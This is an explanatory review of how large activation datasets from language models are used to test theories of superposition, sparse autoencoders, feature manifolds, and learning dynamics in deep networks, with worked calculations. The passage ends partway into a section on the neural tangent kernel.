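# Testing theories of neural network computation with large activation datasets from language models

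## Activations, features and the predictions a theory makes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which anyone with the model's weights can record. Researchers have recorded activations for billions of words of text and use them to test mathematical theories about how deep networks represent information and compute with it.

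The data are unusually complete. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares them to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but adds that these numbers are still not an explanation.

### How a transformer produces activations

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. The number of entries in this vector, the width d, stays the same all the way through the network. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with two components. Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward layer, usually called the MLP, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both components add their output to the vector. For one token, block k computes

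xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where xₖ is the vector after block k, aₖ is the output of attention and mₖ is the output of the MLP. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last block the network scores the vector against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

Strictly, an activation is the vector that one component outputs for one token of one input. Most large datasets record the residual stream because everything passes through it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones.

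*Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a typical recording. The model, Gemma-3-27B, has 62 blocks and a width of 5,376. The researchers saved the starting vector and the output of every block, which gives 63 vectors, or about 339,000 numbers, per token. They discarded the marker that opens each text because its vector contains "massive activations", a few entries of extreme size that can distort later analysis.

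### Rows and storage

Each row of an activation dataset is one such vector, with d numbers for one token at one layer. The same word yields a different row each time it appears, because attention has mixed in information from the text before it. For this reason, *ICA Lens* (2026) ran three models on continuous text rather than isolated tokens. It sampled a million token positions from each model.

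To be usable, a row also needs a label showing which text it came from. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company recorded activations for three billion tokens at one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Fast inference software packs unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into chunks, so Goodfire tagged the vectors with a sequence ID, a token offset and a chunk index. An analyst can use these tags to identify rows from the same document, which are not independent observations.

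The size of a dataset follows from simple arithmetic. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that many studies use, has a width of 2,304. One billion tokens at two bytes per number take

1,000,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.6 terabytes

for a single layer. All 26 layers would take about 120 terabytes, and four-byte precision would double that.

Real collections are much larger. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of analysis tools for the Gemma 3 models, required about 110 petabytes of stored data, some 24,000 times the single-layer file above. The public release consists of the trained tools. The first Gemma Scope needed about 20 pebibytes of activations, and Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Some raw activations have been released, but they tend to cover narrower material.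 *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) published vectors from LLaMA-2-7B as it answered reading-comprehension questions. Each answer takes up 25 megabytes, with 4,096 entries for each of 96 token positions in each of 32 layers.

### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A single entry of an activation rarely has an obvious meaning, so theories need another unit. The usual candidate is the feature, a property of the input that the network is supposed to represent, such as "the subject is plural" or "this text is in French". The linear representation hypothesis claims that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of these directions:

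x ≈ f₁φ₁ + f₂φ₂ + … + fₙφₙ

Here φᵢ is the unit vector in the direction of feature i, and fᵢ measures how strongly the feature is present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the popularity of the term to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) notes that, under the hypothesis, a feature can be a highly nonlinear pattern in the text as long as its encoding in the activation is linear.

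*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three findings that are all called "linear". The first is that a simple classifier, or probe, can read a concept from the activation. The second is that adding a direction to the activation can steer the output. The third is that the whole activation is a mixture of such directions. The third is a much stronger claim, since a probe can read one concept even if most of the activation is not a mixture of such directions.

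*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which a direction can effectively represent a concept. It also lists counterexamples to the strong version, in which directions are the best representation of every concept. These include features that spread over several interacting subspaces. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a similarly strong claim "almost certainly false" for transformer language models. The hypothesis therefore works best as an approximation, and researchers have to measure its error.

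A network of width 2,304 has room for at most 2,304 mutually perpendicular directions, and language plausibly has many more features than that. Superposition is the representation of more features than the activation has dimensions, by means of overlapping directions. The overlap of two features is the inner product φᵢ·φⱼ, and it measures how much they interfere. Reading feature i by an inner product gives

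φᵢ·x ≈ fᵢ + Σ fⱼ(φᵢ·φⱼ), summed over all other features j

and the second term is noise. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√2,304, or 1/48. If 80 other features are active at the same strength as feature i, the noise comes to about √80/48, or 0.19 of the signal. If 2,304 are active, noise and signal are equal. Superposition thus depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at any one token, a condition that Elhage and colleagues studied in a small toy model.

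If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does so. It converts an activation x into a longer list of coefficients f, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from them:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The columns of W_dec form the dictionary of learned directions, and σ is a function that sets small values to zero. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation pattern, is a latent. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, keep this word apart from "feature", because whether a learned latent matches anything the model represents is an open question. Training minimises

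‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where the first term is the reconstruction error, ‖f(x)‖₀ counts the active latents, and λ sets the price of each one. Early SAEs penalised the sum of the coefficients instead of their number. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B has about 16,000 latents, seven times the model's width, and rebuilds each activation from a few dozen of them.

The standard measure of success is explained variance, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures:

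explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

with x̄ the average activation. A dictionary that always returned the average would score zero.

A high score can still be misleading. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) re-measured a published SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 82 active latents per token. The SAE explained 79% of the total variance, but only 74% of the variance in what the paper calls content, which is what remains without the massive component. The unexplained share was 1.246 times as large for content as for the total, both in this SAE and in the other two that the paper lists for this layer. This would happen if all three SAEs reconstructed the massive component almost perfectly and that component held about a fifth of the variance.

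### Three kinds of claim

Theories make different kinds of claims about activations, and evidence for one kind does not necessarily support another.

A claim about what is encoded would be that the activation at "lawyer" contains the information that the subject is plural, although "lawyer" is singular. Researchers need many labelled activations to test this. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) assembled about 2.4 million training vectors per layer for each of two models and labelled every vector with facts such as the tokens that came next and the model's final answer.

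Other claims are about how activations are distributed. For example, the vector at the start token, the marker before "The", is far longer than the vectors at the words that follow, because it has huge entries in the same few coordinates. This holds for nearly any sentence and has nothing to do with plurals. Such patterns can persist when the architecture changes. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that in models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate, protected channel for the answer, the outlier at the start token reappeared inside that channel.

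A stronger claim describes the operation the network performs, for example that an attention component copies "plural" from "letters" to "lawyer" and so makes "were" more probable than "was". A probe that finds the plural at "lawyer" is consistent with this claim, but it would find the plural equally well if no later block used that information.

### Null models and interventions

Each of these claims needs to be compared against a null model, which is a system or dataset that lacks the claimed structure by construction and that researchers analyse in exactly the same way. Examples include random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, a network with random weights and, for a probe, shuffled labels.

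De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, show how such controls help to interpret a result. They trained a language model to write texts that strongly activate a given direction in another model. For one set of 334 concepts, a judge model picked the concept behind the direction from ten candidates in 95.8% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. The same language model without the extra training reached 19.5%, so the set-up alone accounts for a little more than chance. Texts written for a different concept scored 0%, which makes it unlikely that the judge was favouring certain answers.

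Sampling noise alone can make two sets of activations differ, and some comparisons measure by how much. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion activations to generate artificial ones, without assuming that features are linear. They measured the distance between generated and real activations with a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. Because the samples were finite, two sets of real activations from a Llama model of width 2,048 were 0.22 apart. The best diffusion model scored 0.53 and SAE reconstructions scored 1.99. At width 4,096, the distance between sets of real activations rose to 2.60, which would indicate a clearly poor match at width 2,048.

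Researchers test claims about operations with interventions. They change an activation during a forward pass, the computation from input to output, and measure the effect on the output. In the example sentence, they could replace the vector at "letters" with the vector at "letter" in "The letter from the lawyer" and check whether the model now predicts "was".

Interventions can also test a reconstruction. When Luo and colleagues put SAE reconstructions back into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its prediction loss rose by 0.198, compared with 0.051 for reconstructions from their diffusion model. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the diffusion model starts from a half-noised copy of the real activation, while the SAE must rebuild the activation from a few active latents. Interventions can also understate what a component normally does, because other components may take over its function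 when researchers switch it off. Quanta Magazine describes cases of this "self-repair".

### The steps of a test

A quantitative test starts with assumptions simple enough to allow a calculation. Suppose that every block adds a vector of the same typical length s to the residual stream, in a direction unrelated to what is already there. The cross terms then cancel on average, so if we neglect the starting vector, the mean squared length of the residual stream after k blocks is ks². The model therefore predicts that the length grows in proportion to √k.

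*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) recorded the residual stream at five layers of three models and found that its mean length grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama. Under the square-root rule, the number of blocks passed would have to grow about 10-fold, 14-fold and 77-fold. The first two are possible, but the third needs at least 77 blocks, more than the 62 in Gemma-3-27B, so the rule's assumptions look wrong for Llama. Later blocks probably add longer vectors, or several blocks add vectors in a shared direction.

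The last step is to compare the trained models with a null model, here the same network with random weights. Its blocks should produce outputs of roughly equal size in unrelated directions, so it should follow the square-root rule fairly well. So even if all three trained models had matched the prediction, that would not have been evidence of anything they learned.

Researchers hold three views of activation data. The first is that the data reveal sparse features, though critics ask whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) exist in the network or come from the sparsity penalty. The second is that theories should predict aggregate statistics such as lengths, overlaps and error curves, but it remains an open question whether a matching curve is enough to identify one mechanism. The third is that every such finding is an estimate that needs a null hypothesis. Researchers dispute how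 many independent observations a billion tokens provide, and whether the explanation is identifiable, meaning that enough observations could determine it uniquely.

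## The case for sparse features

The first view is that networks store their features in superposition. If so, every row of an activation dataset is a different sparse mixture of the same fixed directions, and an algorithm can recover those directions from enough rows without labels.

Two mathematical results make the idea plausible. First, a high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. If one draws a billion random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, there is about a 99.98% chance that no two overlap by more than 0.2. Second, research in compressed sensing, a field of mathematics, shows that it is often possible to reconstruct a long vector from a much shorter linear summary if most of the vector's entries are zero. Compressed sensing normally assumes that the analyst knows the directions used in the summary, but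 for a language model the algorithm has to learn them too.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues tested whether a network would use this spare room in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress features through a bottleneck, using artificial data so that they knew what the features were.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. It also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error on that feature costs. The network computes

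h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The matrix W compresses the n features into a vector h with m entries, where m is smaller than n. Column Wᵢ is the direction the network assigns to feature i. To reconstruct the features, the network multiplies h by Wᵀ, adds a bias b and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ weights the squared error between feature xᵢ and its reconstruction x′ᵢ.

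Without the ReLU, the loss behaves roughly like

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks when the network represents a feature, and the second is the price of overlap. In this linear case it never pays to represent more features than there are dimensions. The network keeps the m most important features, gives each its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest, however sparse the data are.

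The ReLU reduces this interference when features are sparse, because most inputs with any active features have only one. If an inactive feature points in an opposing direction, its reading is negative and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. A slightly negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too. Errors then arise mainly when several features are active together, which rapidly becomes rarer as sparsity increases.

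Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of the data in a network with five features and two dimensions. With dense data, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The same pattern appeared with 20 features in 5 dimensions and with 80 features in 20 dimensions.

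### Two features in one dimension

One can work out the smallest case by hand. Take two equally important features, each active with probability p = 1 − S, and let h be a single number. The network can use this one dimension for only one feature, with W = [1, 0], or for both, with W = [1, −1].

In the first arrangement h equals x₁, so the network reads feature 1 perfectly. It has no information about feature 2, and the best it can do is to output the average value, p/2, every time. The expected loss is the variance of feature 2:

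p/3 − p²/4

In the shared arrangement h = x₁ − x₂. With zero biases, the two readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If feature 1 is active alone at 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If feature 2 is active alone at 0.8, then h is −0.8 and the readings are again correct. If both are active at 0.8, they cancel and the network reports that neither is present. Whenever both are active, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is 1/6, there are two readings, and both features are active with probability p². The expected loss is therefore

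p²/3

| Probability that a feature is active | Loss with one feature dropped | Loss with the dimension shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

Sharing is better whenever p is below 4/7, or about 0.57, because the loss from dropping a feature falls roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from collisions falls with p². If features are active 1% of the time, sharing cuts the loss by a factor of about 100. Without the ReLU, sharing would give a loss of 2p/3, which at every value of p is worse than dropping a feature.

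The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, the same calculation puts the threshold at p = 0.16. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance and compared them with exact losses for the possible arrangements. In both the theory and the experiment, the best arrangement switched abruptly from one to another as sparsity and importance varied.

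A network in superposition may not represent every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same toy model with equally important features, and distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which feature directions overlap but some features have vectors of length close to zero. Even a perfect analysis of the activations could not recover those features, because the network has discarded them.

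The toy model shows that superposition helps if the world consists of sparse, independent features and the network's task is to preserve them. A language model's task is to predict text, and nobody knows its features in advance. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks. The model also gives quantitative predictions of how loss falls with width, but researchers first tested whether overlapping features could be found in language models at all.

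### Sparse probing in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such features in MLP neurons, the individual numbers inside an MLP just after its nonlinear function. They used k-sparse probes, which are linear classifiers restricted to at most k neurons. If a probe with k = 1 reliably detects French text, the model has something close to a dedicated French neuron. A feature that takes several neurons to detect may be spread across them. The team probed for over 100 features in ten categories, from parts of speech to the occupations of famous people, in seven Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The models are small by current standards and the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it was an early check of the toy model against real networks.

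The clearest evidence of superposition came from 21 compound words such as "social security". In the early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found many neurons that responded to a compound but not to its two words in other combinations. On a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Summing the activations of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because only that phrase activated all three strongly. Compound words suit this scheme well because only one can end at any given token, so two never have to be represented at once. The early layers also had large input weights and strongly negative biases, which a network in the toy model would use to filter out interference.

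In the middle layers, the researchers found neurons that seemed to have a single role, such as detecting French. When they set a French-detecting neuron to zero, the loss on French text rose by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, but by only 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

On average, larger models used fewer neurons per feature, but the trend varied by feature. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew. Those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed, and for some very simple properties of the text, the smallest models had the most concentrated representations. Gurnee and colleagues suggested two causes. Larger models learn rarer features and have enough neurons to dedicate one to some of them. They can also split a coarse feature into finer ones. For example, a small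 model has one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger model can have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and people shouting on the internet.

Gurnee's doctoral thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience* (2025), presents these results as confirmation of the toy model's predictions. That is fair for the compound words but less clearly so for other features. If a probe for "living female soccer player" needs three neurons, the model may have one neuron each for "living", "female" and "plays soccer", without any superposition. The 2023 paper warns about this. Probing also requires a labelled dataset for every feature, so it can only find features researchers already thought to look for.

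### From small transformers to Claude, GPT-4 and Gemma

Sparse autoencoders remove the need for labels. Early ones, trained on small models, learned latents with simple meanings. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes latents that fire only on apostrophes, only on full stops or only on the word "the". The apostrophe latent did not fire on every apostrophe, and removing it lowered the model's prediction of "s" more than that of any other token. It therefore probably marks apostrophes after which the model predicts an "s".

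Anthropic's first SAE results came from a one-layer transformer, and it was not obvious that the method would work on a large model. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. Some latents represented abstract concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

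Templeton and colleagues fitted scaling laws to choose the settings for their largest run. They trained many SAEs with different numbers of latents and training steps, then found the lowest loss for each amount of computation. This loss fell approximately as a power law, so each doubling of computation reduced it by about the same percentage. The best numbers of latents and steps also followed power laws, with the number of latents growing somewhat faster. Anthropic left the units off some of its plots for safety and competitive reasons, which makes it hard to compare the curves with those for other models. The loss is also only a proxy for the quality of a dictionary, which the researchers had no agreed way to measure.

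In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, using activations from 40 billion tokens. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release contained more than 400 SAEs, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with over 30 million latents in total. The SAEs covered every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 and selected layers of the 27B version. According to Google DeepMind (2024), the project took about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B.

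The successor, Gemma Scope 2, appeared in December 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) described it as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab that it knew of. It covers all layers of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with dictionaries of 16,000 to 1 million latents. Google DeepMind found that wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better but had little effect on how well another language model could explain what the latents respond to. Latents that fire rarely tended to be slightly easier to explain than those that fire often.

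In 2026, researchers extended the method to other model families. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used a 10-billion-token sample of educational web text, with a tenth held out for evaluation, and compared dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the smallest model. The recent releases cover more models and layers than earlier ones, but each dictionary is far smaller than the one with 34 million latents that Anthropic used in 2024.

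### Why rare features need so much data

Large datasets are most useful for studying rare features. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens will appear about 50 times in 500 million tokens, but probably not at all in a sample of one million. Language has many such features, since most people, places and technical terms are rarely mentioned.

Even 50 occurrences give only a rough estimate of a feature's direction. Suppose the rest of the activation is five times as long as the feature's own contribution and points in an unrelated direction each time. An estimate from a single occurrence then has an overlap of only 0.2 with the true direction. Averaging 50 occurrences raises the overlap to 0.82, and averaging 2,500, which would take 25 billion tokens, raises it to 0.995. These figures are optimistic because they assume the analyst already knows which tokens contain the feature. An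 SAE has to learn this too, and doing so barely reduces its training loss, because a feature that occurs once in ten million tokens affects the average loss 10,000 times less than an equally strong one that occurs once in a thousand.

Rare features also make it harder to interpret the features that researchers do find. Gurnee and colleagues illustrated one neuron's responses using 300 million tokens. When they searched 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher with a small sample could easily have missed these words. The neuron also responds to many other phrases, which someone looking only at those 20 examples would have missed.

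The Claude dictionaries show how hard it is to get more features by adding latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of ten million tokens. In the smallest dictionary 2% of the latents were dead, in the middle one 35% and in the largest 65%. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so the last eightfold increase in dictionary size produced only about four times as many live latents. Some of the "dead" latents may just be rare. A latent that fires on average once in ten million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in such a sample, and one that fires once in a hundred million has a 90% chance. A longer sample would distinguish rare latents from dead ones. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

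### The error that remains

The main difficulty for this view is that SAEs never reconstruct activations completely. The Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, even with millions of latents. Researchers sometimes call the missing part "dark matter". Google DeepMind lists it, and how much it matters in practice, among the open problems for Gemma Scope 2.

The most favourable explanation is that the missing part consists of still rarer features. If so, researchers will gradually find them with larger dictionaries and more data. Wider SAEs capture features that narrower ones miss, which fits this explanation well.

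Training problems probably account for another part of the error. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that the original type of SAE had trouble detecting which features were present and estimating their strength at the same time. DeepMind switched to JumpReLU, a function that leaves a coefficient unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. The change reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

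Adding latents can make a dictionary worse. In the smallest Qwen3 model, He and colleagues put reconstructed attention outputs back into the network and measured how well it still predicted text. With the same number of active latents, the 65,000-latent dictionaries gave less stable results across layers than the 16,000-latent ones. At layer 2, the larger dictionaries also explained less variance. A larger dictionary could copy a smaller one and leave the extra latents unused, so the lower explained variance must be due to a failure of training rather than missing features. He and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionaries split stable features into inconsistent fragments, or that specific latents take over part of the activity of more general ones.

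Their results also raise doubts about using explained variance as a target. Doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions, so a small remaining error can evidently contain information that the model uses.

### Features that are not one-dimensional

Another explanation is that some features need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. This is an example of a feature manifold, a curved or multi-dimensional shape on which each point stands for a different value. The linear representation hypothesis can accommodate manifolds if each feature gets a small subspace instead of one direction, but standard SAEs still learn individual directions.

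Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, analyzed how such manifolds could affect large dictionaries. They began with the simple case in which each feature is either present or absent and a single latent can capture it. An SAE with N latents then does best by learning the N most common features. If the feature of rank i occurs with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), the loss from the features it misses is proportional to N^−α. This is a power law like those researchers observe, and each new latent captures a new feature. The priority given to common features also agrees with evidence from the Claude dictionaries that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

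With a manifold, extra latents have another use. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the SAEs covered it with more and more latents, each responsible for a shorter arc. The loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of them. Suppose, then, that the loss on a feature falls as n^−β when n latents cover it. The best division of latents makes the last latent assigned to each feature equally useful, which gives

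nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

If β is greater than α, γ is below 1 and the number of features found still grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the sum of i^−γ converges. The most common features then take up a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary 100 times larger finds about 25 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features.

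The loss follows a power law in both cases, with exponent α in one and β in the other. A smooth scaling curve is therefore no evidence that additional latents represent additional features, which weakens one of the main arguments for larger dictionaries.

It is not yet known whether real SAEs have this problem. Michaud and colleagues measured β at about 0.05 on hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, and the higher-dimensional spheres could absorb at least 10,000 latents. But all the points on these spheres lay at the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it would if a feature could be weak or strong, the loss stopped improving after about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against the pessimistic case, since Engels and colleagues had seen such variation in real models.

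The geometry of real dictionaries is also mildly reassuring. If thousands of latents covered one small manifold, many of them would point in almost the same direction. In SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the overlap between neighbouring latents was higher than chance but seldom extreme. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents whose overlap with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined one of these dictionaries more closely and found that those neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens.

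Their estimate of α is less convincing. They ranked the latents of Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire and found that frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in another. From this they inferred an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as −(1 + α), so the measured values would make α negative, which their derivation does not allow. They also caution that latents may not correspond one-to-one with features. The theory also assumes that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, whereas superposition means that they overlap.

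## The case for predicting aggregate statistics

Researchers who hold the second view object that the first is hard to refute, because nobody could say in advance how many latents a dictionary for Claude should contain or how much variance it should miss. They prefer to start from quantities they can calculate, such as the variance of activations along their main directions or the order in which a network learns its task, and then check the calculations against large recordings. They would use the theory to explain single features later.

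### Learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) sets out this programme at length. Simon and colleagues call the theory they expect "learning mechanics" because it would derive the movement of a network's weights during training from known forces, as mechanics derives the motion of physical objects. Researchers specify the architecture, data, loss and update rule, and can record every weight and activation, so Simon and colleagues see complexity, rather than hidden information, as the main obstacle.

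The case for predicting aggregate statistics draws on five lines of evidence. Theorists can already solve some simplified networks exactly. Other networks become tractable when their width or depth goes to infinity, much as the ideal gas law comes from a calculation with infinitely many particles and still describes real gases. Large networks also follow simple empirical laws, such as the power laws that relate test loss to computation, data and network size. Theorists have learned to separate the effects of training settings, such as the learning rate, from those of the architecture. Finally, networks with different architectures often behave alike. For example, several such image generators produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

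One example of this kind of prediction is the empirical law about how the curvature of the loss changes during training. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature λ, gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it becomes unstable once λ exceeds 2/η. In experiments on small images, the largest curvature rose during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed there, in three architectures and at every learning rate shown. These runs used the whole dataset at every step, whereas language models train on small batches with more complicated update rules, for which the theory is less complete.

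Little of the evidence concerns the activations of language models, and laws from other settings may not carry over. In a classifier with C classes, the last-layer activations tend to cluster around one mean per class, and these means form a regular simplex, a shape whose corners are all equally far apart. The cosine between any two means, measured from their centre, is then −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes. A language model chooses among tokens instead of classes, and Gemma-3-270M has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens but a width of only 640. A regular simplex in 640 dimensions can have at most 641 corners, so the law would need a different form for this model.

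Simon and colleagues also prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees for the worst case. For example, suppose that no two features in a model of width 2,304 overlap by more than 0.2. If 80 other features are active at equal strength, this guarantees only that the noise from interference is at most 80 × 0.2 = 16 times the signal, which is useless. Researchers can compare the earlier estimate of typical noise, 0.19 of the signal, with data. However, that estimate holds only if the overlaps behave as though they were random, and it does not limit the noise on the rare input where many of them add up.

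Learning mechanics would complement the study of features rather than replace it. Nobody can write down a formula that tells cats from dogs in a photograph, so a mathematical theory is unlikely to explain what a latent means. Simon and colleagues compare mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer trained networks, to biology and their own programme to physics. Interpretability researchers would supply phenomena to explain, and theorists would work out when the usual assumptions hold, such as that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. The two groups already overlap, since Eric Michaud, who analyzed how SAEs scale on feature manifolds, is one of Simon's co-authors.

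### A deep linear network, from assumptions to prediction

A deep linear network has several layers but no nonlinear functions. With two layers it computes

f(x) = W₂W₁x

The output is linear in x, but training is not a linear process, because the loss contains products of weights from different layers.

Suppose the network has to learn a fixed matrix M, so that the correct answer is Mx. We assume that the entries of x are uncorrelated with variance 1, that the gradient steps are very small, and that the initial weights are small and aligned with the task. Any matrix M splits into separate modes, each of which connects one input direction to one output direction with a strength s. Under these assumptions the modes do not affect each other. If a is the first layer's weight for a mode and b the second layer's, the network has learned the strength u = ab. The loss on the mode is ½(s − ab)²,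 and gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab)
db/dt = a(s − ab)

The difference a² − b² never changes, since both squares grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab). If a and b start out equal, they therefore stay equal, and

du/dt = 2u(s − u)
u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where u₀ is the initial value of u. This is an S-shaped curve. For a long time almost nothing happens, then the network learns the mode quickly and levels off at s. Strong modes come first, as these values for u₀ = 0.001 show:

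| Strength of the mode | Time to learn 10% | Time to learn 50% | Time to learn 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 |
| 0.3 | 5.84 | 9.50 | 13.16 |

The network nearly finishes learning each mode before it starts the next. This staggering is an effect of depth. With a single layer, the equation would be du/dt = s − u, and every mode would reach 50% of its final value at about t = 0.69, regardless of its strength. The single-layer network is therefore a natural null model.

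The calculation also predicts how hidden activations change during training. The hidden activation is W₁x, and its covariance matrix has one eigenvalue a² = u for each mode. If we record hidden activations at many points during training, the eigenvalues should rise from near zero one after another, each along an S-curve, and end at the strengths of the modes in M. The prediction has no free parameters, because the task fixes s and the initial weights fix u₀. Saxe and colleagues solved this model in 2014, and Simon and colleagues reproduce their comparison with simulations as an example of theory matching experiment. The agreement is looser in nonlinear networks. They often learn simple functions before complex ones, but no comparable formula predicts when they learn each one.

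The same example is a good argument for predicting aggregate statistics. If we rotate the hidden layer and undo the rotation in W₂, every hidden neuron changes but the function and the eigenvalues stay the same. No theory could predict what a particular neuron does in such a network, because that depends on the random initial weights. The argument is weaker for real networks. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the hidden layer generally changes the function, and the massive activations of transformers occur in the same few coordinates on almost every text.

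### Repairing a model that fails

Theorists can also make a network linear in its weights instead of its inputs. If each weight changes very little during training, the effect of the changes on the output is approximately linear. One can then describe training through the neural tangent kernel (NTK),

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over all weights w

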